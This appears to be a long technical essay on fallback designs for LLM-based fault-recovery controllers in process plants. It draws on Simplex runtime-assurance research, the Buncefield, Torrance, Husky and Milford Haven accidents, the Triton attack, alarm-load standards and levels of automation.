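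One answer is to check only the current situation while the system runs, instead of proving in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) do this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, so neither controller needs to be verified beforehand, or even understood from the inside. They prove that the architecture is safe, and in their case studies it prevented collisions between robots and between simulated F-16s even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. In designs of this kind, if a check takes too long, the system uses a safe sequence of commands it has already stored.

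A plant with a digital twin could do something similar by simulating, before each attempt, what would happen if the backup started right after that attempt. This takes one simulation per attempt, which can run while the LLM is writing. But one simulation covers only one possible future, so to be useful as a safety check, it would have to include the worst disturbance the engineers consider plausible, and the twin would have to represent the fault correctly.

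### When the fault also disables the backup

A more serious problem for process plants is that Simplex was designed for faulty software in a working machine, whereas an AI controller for fault recovery is used when the machine itself has a fault. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) points out that physical damage can change how a system behaves, so that the recoverable set calculated for the intact system no longer applies.

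Suppose the tank's feed valve sticks and the backup needs 6 minutes instead of 3. At an inflow of 2, it must start by the time the tank holds 88 cubic metres, which leaves four attempts instead of seven. At an inflow of 4, it would have had to start at 76, so the tank was already unrecoverable when the fault appeared. A decision module still using the 3-minute figure at that inflow would allow two more attempts and then hand over to a backup that couldn't succeed.

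Wang and colleagues add a monitor that estimates how far the system's behaviour has departed from the model. Control passes to the backup when that estimate exceeds a threshold or when the system is about to leave the recoverable set. They design the backup to tolerate a range of physical changes, such as extra friction from a damaged wheel on a cart that balances a pendulum.

This helps with faults that change the process gradually or moderately, such as fouling. But RSimplex assumes that the disturbance stays within a known bound, that failures don't follow each other too quickly, and that no sensor or actuator fails. The last assumption excludes stuck valves, failed pumps and false readings, which make up most of the faults in the LLM experiments.

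For faults that can disable a backup, it is better to have more than one, each using different equipment. If the tank's feed valve sticks, a second backup could open the outlet or start another pump. The decision module would first have to check which backups still work, and count only those when it calculates the time remaining. If none work, it should shut the plant down immediately through the SIS.

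The backup's software can also fail. The guarantee in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* holds only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, and the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the complex controller, the backup and the decision module share a computer, an operating system crash could therefore stop all three. Sha suggests putting the backup directly into a programmable chip, where operating system faults can't affect it.

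### Handing control back

Once the backup has lowered the level enough to make the tank recoverable again, a naive rule would immediately return control to the AI controller. If the tank then holds 93 cubic metres and the inflow goes back to 2, the backup has to step in again half a minute later. Each switch disturbs the plant and wears the valves.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the decision module switch back only when the system is both safe and stable. For the tank, that could mean the level is below 80 cubic metres and has stopped changing. The gap between 94 and 80 cubic metres serves the same purpose as the 3 K gap in OperAItor's high-temperature function. If the AI controller has already failed to solve a fault, it makes sense to also require a repair or an operator's approval before switching back, because otherwise the controller will probably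 repeat the same unsuccessful proposals.

Switching controllers can also jolt the plant if the two command very different valve positions. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes sending the plant a weighted mixture of both commands and shifting the weights gradually. This is smoother, but a proof that the backup is safe doesn't extend to a mixture of its commands and an unproven controller's. The gradual shift also takes time, so it is more suitable for handing control back to the AI than for an emergency.

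Sha and colleagues' procedure for installing new software avoids mixing. The new controller first runs on live data while the system monitors its output without using it, and it takes control only once that output has settled. An AI controller could return to service the same way, with the backup in charge until the AI's proposals have passed the validator for a while.

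## Two protective actions that failed: Buncefield in 2005 and Torrance in 2015

A backup controller itself needs a dependable fallback, usually a safety function that trips the plant or a standby condition that engineers have defined in advance. Each has failed in a well-documented accident. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a high-level switch did not stop a tank from overflowing. At ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, fuel vapour reached a source of sparks while a unit was in its planned standby condition. Neither site used an AI controller, so all claims about AI controllers in this section are inferred from how the equipment and procedures failed.

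### The night Tank 912 overflowed

According to *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency), a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 cubic metres, at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the level on the control room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. All three high-level alarms used the reading from this gauge, so none could sound. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms to tell them when to act. They had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack.

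At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, forming a white cloud that spread in the still air to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a weekday.

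The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to 900, and nobody told the supervisors. If all of it went into Tank 912, about 1,400 cubic metres would have entered at the lower rate in the 152 minutes between the gauge sticking and the overflow, so nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity was still free when the gauge stuck. Between 220 and 360 cubic metres would have arrived in the 24 minutes from the start of the overflow to the explosion, which fits the official figure of more than 250 spilled.

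The rise in flow is a real case of the changing inflow in the earlier tank example. With 300 cubic metres of space left, it would have cut the remaining time from 33 minutes to 20. The staff had two and a half hours in total, far more than most fallbacks need, but they had no sign of a fault.

An AI controller would probably have missed the stuck gauge too. If it looks for an action only when a reading becomes abnormal, it wouldn't start looking while the level reading stayed steady, so it would never reach its attempt limit. A digital twin that takes its level from the same gauge would also show a tank that had stopped filling. Comparing the inflow with the level would expose the fault, since 550 cubic metres an hour should fill another 9 percent of this tank every hour. However, the supervisors couldn't see the flow in two of the depot's three pipelines, or even whether those lines were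 running. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, reports that the gauging system had an alarm for levels that didn't change as the operator expected, but that apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

### A switch that could pass its test and still not work

The last protection against an overflow was a high-level switch, independent of the gauge, that was meant to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. A lid floated on the petrol in the tank. If the lid rose too far, it would lift a weight hanging from the switch, which would move a magnet and start the shutdown.

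TAV Engineering, the manufacturer, had added a lever so that technicians could test the switch without filling the tank. Raising the lever had the same effect as lifting the weight. The lever had to be horizontal in normal use, but it could also go below horizontal because the same model could detect low levels in other tanks, where technicians tested it by lowering the lever. On Tank 912, the lower position served no purpose and disabled the switch.

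A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. TAV did not explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After a test, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it.

The test hid the problem because a technician who raised the lever would presumably have heard the alarm as usual, even if the lever had been in the lower position for months. The technician could then have left the switch disabled again. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that maintenance tests indicated a working switch while operating staff said otherwise.

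The usual PFD formula assumes that a proof test leaves the equipment as good as new. If technicians leave a switch disabled after one test in ten, its PFD cannot fall below about 0.1, however often they test it. A proof test of a seldom-used safety function therefore needs to end with a check, preferably by a second person, that the function is back in service. TAV's remedy after the accident, a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, was better still.

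### Separate sensors, shared neglect

The gauge and the switch were nominally independent, and they failed for different reasons. But Motherwell looked after both, and the same site managers failed to keep track of either. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell. Nobody found the cause. The failures were missing from the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

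The depot had also tolerated broken switches. In April 2004 staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank until the new one arrived in July. The neighbouring Tank 911 had run for at least nine months without a working switch. The Competent Authority points out that weaknesses in the gauge and the switch each increased reliance on the other device. The switch was intended as a rare last resort, but the tank's ordinary gauge failed every week, so one supervisor had asked for a second switch.

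The control room screen also displayed a red emergency stop button meant to close the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline that was filling Tank 912, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

If an AI controller's fallback had been to press that button, the software would have sent the command and recorded a successful handover, and no valve would have moved. Before naming such a stop as the fallback, a designer would have to:

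- follow the command all the way to the valve and watch the valve close;
- confirm that the flow actually stops, using a measurement that the AI controller does not rely on;
- find out what state each test leaves the equipment in, and who checks it;
- decide what the AI controller may do while the fallback is out of service.

If an AI controller is allowed to take certain risks only because a safety function backs it up, it should not be allowed to take them while that function is under repair. At Buncefield, this rule would have meant taking Tank 912 out of use in April 2004.

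Five companies were convicted, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their combined fines and costs at almost £10 million. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside the tank. The advice is sound, but the failed switch was already meant to be the depot's high-integrity layer, and a better device would have needed the same care after each test.

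### Torrance: 44 hours in Safe Park

A fluid catalytic cracking unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products, mainly gasoline, using a hot powdered catalyst. The powder circulates between a reactor, where it meets the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns off the carbon deposited on it. The two vessels are connected, so the fuel in one must always be kept apart from the air in the other. Gas from the regenerator drives an expander, a kind of turbine, and then passes through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates that spark in normal use.

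The official account of the Torrance explosion is *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). At 12:50 pm on 16 February 2015, vibration in the expander reached its limit, and the control system automatically put the unit into Safe Park, a predefined standby condition. The valves between the reactor and regenerator closed, the oil feed stopped, the air blower and expander shut down, and steam flowed into the reactor. The main distillation column, which normally receives the reactor's products, still contained hydrocarbons, and the precipitator stayed on.

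Two barriers were supposed to keep fuel and air apart. Catalyst would pile up on the closed slide valve below the reactor and plug the pipe to the regenerator. Steam would keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the column, so that hydrocarbons could not flow back into the reactor.

The catalyst barrier failed within minutes. Over six years, abrasive powder had worn away about 100 square centimetres of the valve, and the catalyst drained through the gap. The steam barrier held, so nothing happened for almost two days.

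Meanwhile, staff tried four times to restart the expander, and managers then decided to open it. The pipework did not allow the isolation that the refinery's rules required, so the managers reused a Variance, an approved exception to those rules, that engineers had written for a similar job in 2012. One manager took it to five others individually for approval, and nobody checked whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012.

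On the morning of 18 February, workers found steam blowing out of a pipe joint they had opened near the expander. It had come through the worn valve, which meant that the catalyst barrier was gone. In meeting notes from that morning, a manager asked, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", but the work continued. To let people approach the joint safely, a supervisor ordered a cut in the steam flowing up the riser, the reactor's inlet pipe, from about 9.1 tonnes an hour to 3.4. By 7:16 the cut was complete, and the reactor pressure was too low to hold back the hydrocarbons in the column. They flowed into the reactor, through the worn valve and on towards the precipitator.

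At 8:07 one supervisor's personal gas monitor sounded, but work near the expander continued. At about 8:40 several monitors sounded, and operators began to evacuate the unit. They also raised the riser steam to almost 16 tonnes an hour. This was the right correction, but the hydrocarbons had already passed the valve. The unit was no longer in the set of states from which more steam could recover it, as defined in the previous section. At 8:48 the precipitator exploded.

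Four contractors sought first aid for injuries suffered while fleeing. A large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

### Why the procedure had worked in 2012

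The Variance set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, or about 0.9 tonnes. ExxonMobil had no calculation to support this figure. When hydrocarbons began to flow back into the reactor, the steam flow was several times this minimum and slightly higher than during the successful job in 2012.

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced steam flow to the riser | About 3 tonnes an hour | About 3.4 tonnes an hour |
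| Main column pressure, above atmospheric | About 0.3 bar | About 0.6 bar |
| Catalyst on the closed valve | Stayed in place | Drained within minutes |
| Outcome | No incident | Explosion |

The column pressure had doubled because a heat exchanger was leaking light naphtha into hot oil, where it vaporised. ExxonMobil had planned to clean and inspect this exchanger in September 2013, but a valve that should have isolated it would not close, so the company kept the exchanger running. The company's review had classed such a leak as a minor financial matter. The 2012 job was weak evidence that the steam flow was enough, because it had succeeded with a lower column pressure and a working second barrier. The Variance recorded neither as a condition.

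Operators could not tell directly that a barrier had failed, because ExxonMobil inferred the catalyst plug from the valve's closed position and a safe pressure difference from the steam flow. The CSB suggests measuring the catalyst level and the pressure difference directly, with a limit on each that triggers a full shutdown. ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating in it, so there was no written limit defining when the standby condition was no longer safe.

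The maintenance tests had a similar gap. ExxonMobil classed the slide valve as safety-critical and periodically closed it part of the way to prove that it moved, but this could not show whether it would seal. The same valve also controlled the catalyst flow every day, which wore it out. The independence rules discussed earlier are meant to prevent control and protection from sharing a final element in this way. Some units have a second valve in series that closes only in standby, so it is less exposed to wear.

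The safeguard for the ignition source, the precipitator, also worked only in normal operation. Carbon monoxide analysers were supposed to detect flammable gas on its way there, because ExxonMobil's engineers expected any stray hydrocarbons to burn partially in the regenerator and produce carbon monoxide. In Safe Park the regenerator was too cool for that, so the hydrocarbons reached the precipitator unburned and the analysers did not detect them.

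An operator questioned the steam figure, and a supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it. An LLM with access to the plant's documents could make the same mistake more readily, because an approved procedure that had worked once before is the kind of precedent it would retrieve. A validator that required at least 0.9 tonnes of steam an hour would have accepted 3.4, as would a digital twin that modelled the valve as intact.

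A designer would therefore have to list the physical conditions that make a standby state safe before naming it as the fallback, and have the plant measure each one for as long as the standby lasts. Valve signals that show closed are not enough to count the handover as complete. The designer would also need a step to take if a condition fails, and a rule about which other work may continue during the standby. After the accident, the CSB recommended similar requirements for individual devices: state each one's safety function, the consequence if it fails, how to test it and how long it stays fit for use, in every operating mode including Safe Park. The refinery's new owner wrote a Safe Park procedure and, according to the CSB, changed the control logic so that losing the main air blower also switches off the precipitator.

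### Would a full shutdown have been safer?

The CSB gives four main reasons why ExxonMobil stayed in Safe Park after the catalyst barrier had failed. Nobody analysed the danger of relying on steam alone, and no procedure required a shutdown when a barrier was missing. Restarting is also faster from standby than from a complete shutdown, and the company believed that one could expose workers to greater hazards. That belief had some basis, as a cracking unit at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded during a planned shutdown three years later.

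Workers at the Husky Superior refinery stopped the oil feed at 5:40 am on 26 April 2018, according to the CSB's *Factual Investigative Update*, and the explosion came a little more than four hours later. The CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) describes how gas flowed in the opposite direction from Torrance. Air from the regenerator passed through a worn slide valve into the reactor, then through the main column into vessels full of hydrocarbons. Debris punctured an asphalt tank, and the spilled asphalt caught fire about two hours later. Thirty-six people sought medical attention, and the damage was about $550 million.

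The operators had closed the valve correctly, but following the written procedure made matters worse. The company that licensed the technology specified a higher pressure in the reactor than in the regenerator, but Husky's procedure specified the opposite, which pushed air towards the fuel. Neither the refinery's process engineers nor any outside expert had reviewed the procedure for at least 25 years. Husky's staff knew about Torrance, but they understood it as a case of fuel reaching the air side and did not recognise that air could also reach the fuel side.

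The CSB's *Husky Investigation Update* notes that the slide valve had eroded, but not abnormally. Both refineries were relying on a valve for a task it may not have been designed for, near the end of a long run between overhauls. A designer who makes "normal shutdown" the AI controller's fallback would therefore have to check the procedure against the original design information and confirm that worn equipment can still carry it out.

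### How often stopping and starting go wrong

Engineers call start-ups, shutdowns, standby and emergencies transient operations. *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by two ExxonMobil engineers, estimates that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10 percent of its time in these operations but has more than half of its process safety incidents during them. On those figures, incidents are at least nine times as frequent per hour in transient operations as in normal running. The article describes a hazard review for transient operations, which ExxonMobil had introduced at more than 90 percent of its manufacturing sites by about 2010. In 2015, Torrance still had no procedure for operating in Safe Park.

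Other counts give lower shares, mainly because they count different things:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| ExxonMobil engineers | More than half of incidents in transient operations |
| CSB digest | Incidents five times as frequent in start-up as in normal operation |
| Clarke | About 36 percent of major losses both operations-related and in transient operations |
| AIChE | 3 of 38 major incidents in the start-up of continuous equipment |

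The CSB digest also repeats the figure of one half, but takes it from the ExxonMobil engineers' article, which relies on a 1998 analysis. The fivefold ratio comes from a 1992 survey of large losses. Clarke (2022), who works for an insurer, provides more recent evidence in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*. Failures in operations were the main cause of 57 percent of major losses, and 63 percent of those occurred during transient operations, or 36 percent of all major losses. Start-up was by far the most common trigger. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2005) reports the lowest share, about 8 percent, but the three incidents it counts killed 22 people.

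These shares overstate the danger of stopping a healthy plant, because the broad category includes emergencies and runaway reactions. A plant already in trouble is more likely to be shutting down, and the shutdown is counted whether or not it did any harm. Even so, the figures are not evidence that a stop is free of risk.

### What a stopped plant still needs

Material left in the vessels after the feed stops can still be dangerous. At First Chemical's plant in Mississippi in 2002, staff had shut down a distillation column five weeks earlier and believed it was isolated. According to the CSB, steam leaking through closed valves slowly heated about 4,500 litres of reactive liquid still inside, until it decomposed and exploded. Nobody was treating the column as a running process, although its temperature still needed monitoring.

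Other materials have to stay hot. The CSB's *Management of Change* describes a 1998 power cut at a plant that processed tarry oil. Power returned after two hours, but steam took another ten hours. By then the oil in the pipes had cooled and begun to solidify, so operators could not inject steam by the normal route. A fallback that works for a short stop may fail in a longer one, so a designer would have to know how long each utility could be unavailable.

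When a plant stops, it also needs somewhere to put its material. At BP Amoco's plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001, a failed start-up sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic into a tank meant for diverted material. The plastic decomposed, foamed and blocked the tank's vent. Twelve hours after the attempted start-up, workers opened the tank's cover, and the pressure behind it blew the cover off and killed three of them. An AI controller that stops and restarts a unit several times could fill such a tank faster than the tank's designers assumed, even if every stop went to plan.

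Switching to spare equipment, which LLMs do often in the simulated plants described earlier, can be just as hazardous. Clarke describes a 2013 explosion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana. During the 16 months that a spare heat exchanger stood ready, propane leaked into it or entered through a valve opened by mistake. Closed valves cut the exchanger off from its pressure relief. When hot water began to flow through it, the propane expanded, and the exchanger burst about three minutes later. Two people died. OperAItor's spare pumps start in a known condition, but a validator for a real plant would have to check what is inside the spare and whether its relief path is open.

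Emergency provisions can also create hazards. At Formosa Plastics in Illinois in 2004, an interlock prevented workers from opening the bottom valve of a pressurised reactor. A former owner had added a bypass so that operators could connect an overheating reactor to an empty one in an emergency. A worker cleaning another reactor apparently went to the wrong one and used the bypass to open its valve, and five people died. If a fallback needs to override an interlock, the designer must ensure that nobody, human or AI, can use the override at any other time.

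Finally, units depend on each other. At Torrance, hot gas from the cracking unit raised steam for use around the refinery, and oil from its main column heated a distillation column in a neighbouring unit. Stopping the cracking unit cuts off both the steam and the heat. At Buncefield, staff gave two of the pipelines priority because they feared a financial penalty for slowing them. An AI controller that supervises one unit would not detect most of these effects, so the designer would have to ask the people who run the neighbouring units how a sudden stop would affect those units.

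### The cost of unwanted trips

An active fallback will sometimes trip a plant that did not need stopping, and each unwanted trip means an extra restart.

The nine-to-one ratio allows a rough estimate of the effect. If a plant spends 10 percent of its time in transient operations, and an AI controller adds one unnecessary stop a month, with each stop and restart lasting a day, the time in transition rises to about 13 percent and the total number of incidents rises by about 15 percent. The real increase could well be lower, since the ratio includes plants that were already in trouble. But the estimate is high enough that a designer can't assume the lowest possible attempt limit is the cautious choice.

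If the fault would have ended in a trip anyway, the plant has to restart either way, so the restart is not a reason to avoid stopping early. An early, orderly stop is then the better choice, if it has passed the kinds of checks that were missing at Buncefield and Torrance.

### Triton: a safety system within reach of the network

Unwanted trips can also be a sign of a problem with the safety system itself. In 2017, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, attackers placed malware known as Triton on the safety system of a refinery outside the United States. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the target as a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The indictment alleges that the attackers wanted to stop the safety system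 from working while it appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. The plant was fortunate that the fault led to a trip, because a silently disabled safety system, like Buncefield's switch, would have appeared normal while unable to act. With an AI controller, one intruder or one faulty connection could affect both the controller and the SIS that is supposed to take over from it. Before naming a networked SIS as the fallback, a designer would have to trace every connection between the two, including those used only for maintenance, and confirm that the safety functions still act when the network is disconnected.

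## Manual takeover: the Milford Haven refinery explosion and later research

It makes sense to use a human operator as the fallback, because an operator doesn't depend on a network connection, can question a bad procedure, and may think of a remedy that nobody planned for. Whether the operator succeeds depends on how much they know about the plant when they take over and how long they have to act. In 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, lost control of the plant even though they had several hours to act.

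### Five hours of trying to recover

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm upset several units at once. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. The units it fed, which belonged to the Pembroke Cracking Company, also shut down that morning, except for the catalytic cracking unit, which staff kept running. It was the same type of unit as the one at Torrance.

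In that unit, the valve at the outlet of a process vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare. A drum on the flare line was meant to catch liquid, but it was not designed for this much. Liquid broke through and the drum's outlet pipe failed, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. The cloud reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the storm had upset the plant. The explosion also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening.

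In its full investigation report, published in 1997, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. The two operators faced an alarm every 2.3 seconds on average and could hardly have read them all, let alone responded.

The operators most needed to know that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving. Comparing the two flows would have revealed the closed valve, whatever its indicator showed. But HSE found that the control panel's graphics gave no proper overview of the process. It also criticised the maintenance of the plant and its instruments, and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed.

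An AI controller could make this comparison quickly if it had been programmed to. But if its digital twin took the valve's position from the same faulty signal, the twin would show an open outlet, and a handover message based on it would pass the mistake on to the operator.

HSE also lists the attempts to keep the unit running among the failures, since staff should have shut it down. They had no limit on the number of attempts. If an AI controller stops after four rejections and calls a person, that person may keep trying for hours. The deadline for starting a shutdown should therefore be tied to the fault and apply to whoever is handling it, whether the controller or a person.

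The 1997 report's recommendations addressed most of these problems. It called for displays that give an overview of the process, including how much material enters and leaves, and for no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor, with the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish from the rest. It also recommended training staff to work under high stress and giving them clear guidance on when to start a shutdown. Finally, the report said that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm from the control system. This recommendation rules out a design in which the AI controller's only fallback is to call an operator.

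### What automation leaves for people

Eleven years before the explosion, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why manual takeover is so hard. Designers automate the tasks they understand, perhaps because they consider people unreliable, and leave the operator with an often arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the hard parts harder.

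One reason is that operators lose skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After months of watching automation, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

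An AI controller would give operators even less practice at taking over. The plant in the earlier example has one serious fault a month, and its AI controller resolves nine out of ten, so operators take over 1.2 times a year. If five crews share the shifts, each crew takes over about once in four years.

Another reason is that an operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once must rely on minimal information.

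Operators can't be expected to watch closely all the time. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write a log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

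Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. An AI controller has more ways of doing this than an ordinary control loop. For example, it might keep the temperature of a fouled reactor normal by lowering the feed a little every week, so that the operator takes over only when almost no cooling capacity is left. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. The passive fallback in most OperAItor configurations is not obvious, because the AI controller just stops sending commands.

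She recommends automatic shutdown when stopping is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is acceptable, in her view, if the process can safely wait several minutes while somebody works out what is happening. A process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and it should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with a few thoroughly practised actions, but they need frequent training on a realistic simulator. Since the most successful automation gives operators the least practice, it may need the largest investment in training.

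### How many alarms and how many minutes

Alarm guidance gives designers some numbers for the load on an operator. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide, regards an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. It also judges the first ten minutes after a major upset:

| Alarms in the first ten minutes | Judgement in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
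| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 | Excessive, and likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system |

At Milford Haven, alarms came at a rate of about 257 per ten minutes. A message that an AI controller had found no validated action would have been one of about 26 alarms in a minute. Such a message needs its own place on the screen and its own sound.

ISA-18.2, the American alarm standard, defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and suggests that floods take up less than 1 percent of the time. That allows up to 88 hours of floods a year. An AI controller is most likely to reach its attempt limit during a large upset, so even in a plant that meets the target, most handovers to the operator could happen during a flood.

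The usual figures for how much time an operator needs come from layer-of-protection analysis, which estimates accident frequency by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent layers. Analysts commonly assign an operator's response to an alarm a PFD of 0.1, the same one-in-ten failure rate as in the HSE guidance described earlier. This value requires a clear alarm, a simple and documented action, and enough time to respond, commonly at least ten minutes. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, whose handbook popularised the method, allows a PFD as low as 0.01 only when the operator has about forty minutes.

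These figures make it possible to calculate how long an AI controller can keep searching before the operator loses the credit. Let T be the time from the fault to the trip, d the time to detect the fault, and a the time the operator's remedy needs to take effect. If nobody calls the operator until the AI controller gives up, the search can last at most

T − d − a − 10 minutes.

The next table applies this to faults from the OperAItor benchmark, assuming two minutes for detection and two for the remedy to work.

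| Fault | Fault to trip (min) | Time for the AI's search (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump fails | 6.9 | None |
| Product pump fails | 12.4 | None |
| Condenser loses cooling | 13.2 | None |
| Reflux drum leaks | 36 | 22 |
| Same leak, after the LLM lowered the level setpoint | 13 | None |

With the drum leak, 22 minutes is enough for eleven average decisions by GPT-5 nano with the digital twin, or three by Mistral 7B. For the three equipment failures above it, the operator would not get ten minutes even if the AI controller never searched. A designer may still call an operator for those faults, and the operator will often succeed, but the safety calculation should not rely on that.

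The last row is the run, described earlier, in which GPT-5 nano made the leak worse.

### A fault selected for being difficult

The one-in-ten figure applies to a simple, documented action. But an operator who takes over from an AI controller faces harder faults on average, because the controller has already dealt with the easy ones.

Suppose the AI controller fails on one fault in ten and operators, working alone, would also miss one in ten. If these failures are independent, both fail on one fault in a hundred. If operators miss half of the faults that defeat the AI controller, because those faults are obscure or the instruments are wrong, both fail on one in twenty. If they miss exactly the same faults, both fail on one in ten, and the AI controller adds no protection. Which case applies depends on how often operators succeed on the faults that an LLM could not solve, and nobody has published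 that figure.

The operator may do better than this suggests when the AI controller failed for reasons specific to it. For example, GPT-4o-mini tended to turn on an extra pump, which a trained person would be unlikely to do. In the OperAItor condenser faults, however, no single permitted action kept the plant within its limits, so an operator with the same controls would have had to find a combination of actions, use something outside the AI controller's permissions, or shut the plant down.

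### Levels of automation, and who holds the fallback

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels for dividing work between people and computers, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (Isaksson, 2019), a talk for the automation company ABB, reproduces their list. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then tells the human.

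An AI controller that sends validated actions straight to the plant works at about level 7. When it finds no validated action, the operator suddenly has to work at level 4 or below, where the computer at most suggests an action.

A shutdown at level 6 would make the drop less abrupt. In the reactor example, the software could announce at minute 3 that an orderly shutdown will start at minute 8 unless the operator cancels it. Given what happened at Milford Haven, the software should probably accept a cancellation only if an independent measurement shows that cooling has returned. Otherwise, an optimistic operator could keep a failing plant running.

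In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single ladder of automation levels with separate scales for collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The four scales are more useful than the ladder for planning a handover. An AI controller that can't choose an action may still be good at collecting trends and forecasting the time to a trip, and can keep doing both for the operator. However, if the controller failed because its diagnosis was wrong, its forecast will be wrong too.

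For plants, ABB adapted the six levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2019), in *The Autonomous Industrial Plant*, the paper behind the talk, ask how feasible full autonomy is in the process industry. Isaksson gives these roles:

| Level | Faults in the control room | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People handle everything | In complete control |
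| 1 | Alarms notify people, who handle the fault | Specify setpoints |
| 2 | People correct faults with decision support | Specify intent |
| 3 | Automation corrects known deviations; people get decision support for unknown faults | Confirm actions and act as fallback |
| 4 | Automation corrects and avoids faults in certain situations | Supervise |
| 5 | Automation corrects and avoids faults in all situations | May be absent |

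At the lower levels, people are responsible throughout, so they are the fallback. Level 3 explicitly assigns them that role. At level 4, they supervise a system that is mostly in control, and the scheme does not specify who takes over if that system fails. At level 5, the automation has to be its own fallback.

The LLM designs described earlier don't fit neatly into this scheme. They let software act on unexpected faults, where level 3 allows only decision support, but many keep level 3's human fallback. The operator therefore has the same duties as someone who confirms every action, but gets only as much practice as a supervisor.

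A plant can also be at several levels of autonomy at once. In the ABB article *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, Wiese puts start-up at level 0 because people run it themselves. An AI controller that normally works at level 4 could therefore hand over a unit that its operators have to restart at level 0.

In ABB's comparison with cars, driving has few setpoints, essentially speed and lane position, and any driver can drive any car. A plant has dozens to hundreds of setpoints, and Isaksson notes that operators can't easily switch between plants. A company that plans to cover many plants from one remote centre would therefore need people who know each plant well enough to take it over during an upset.

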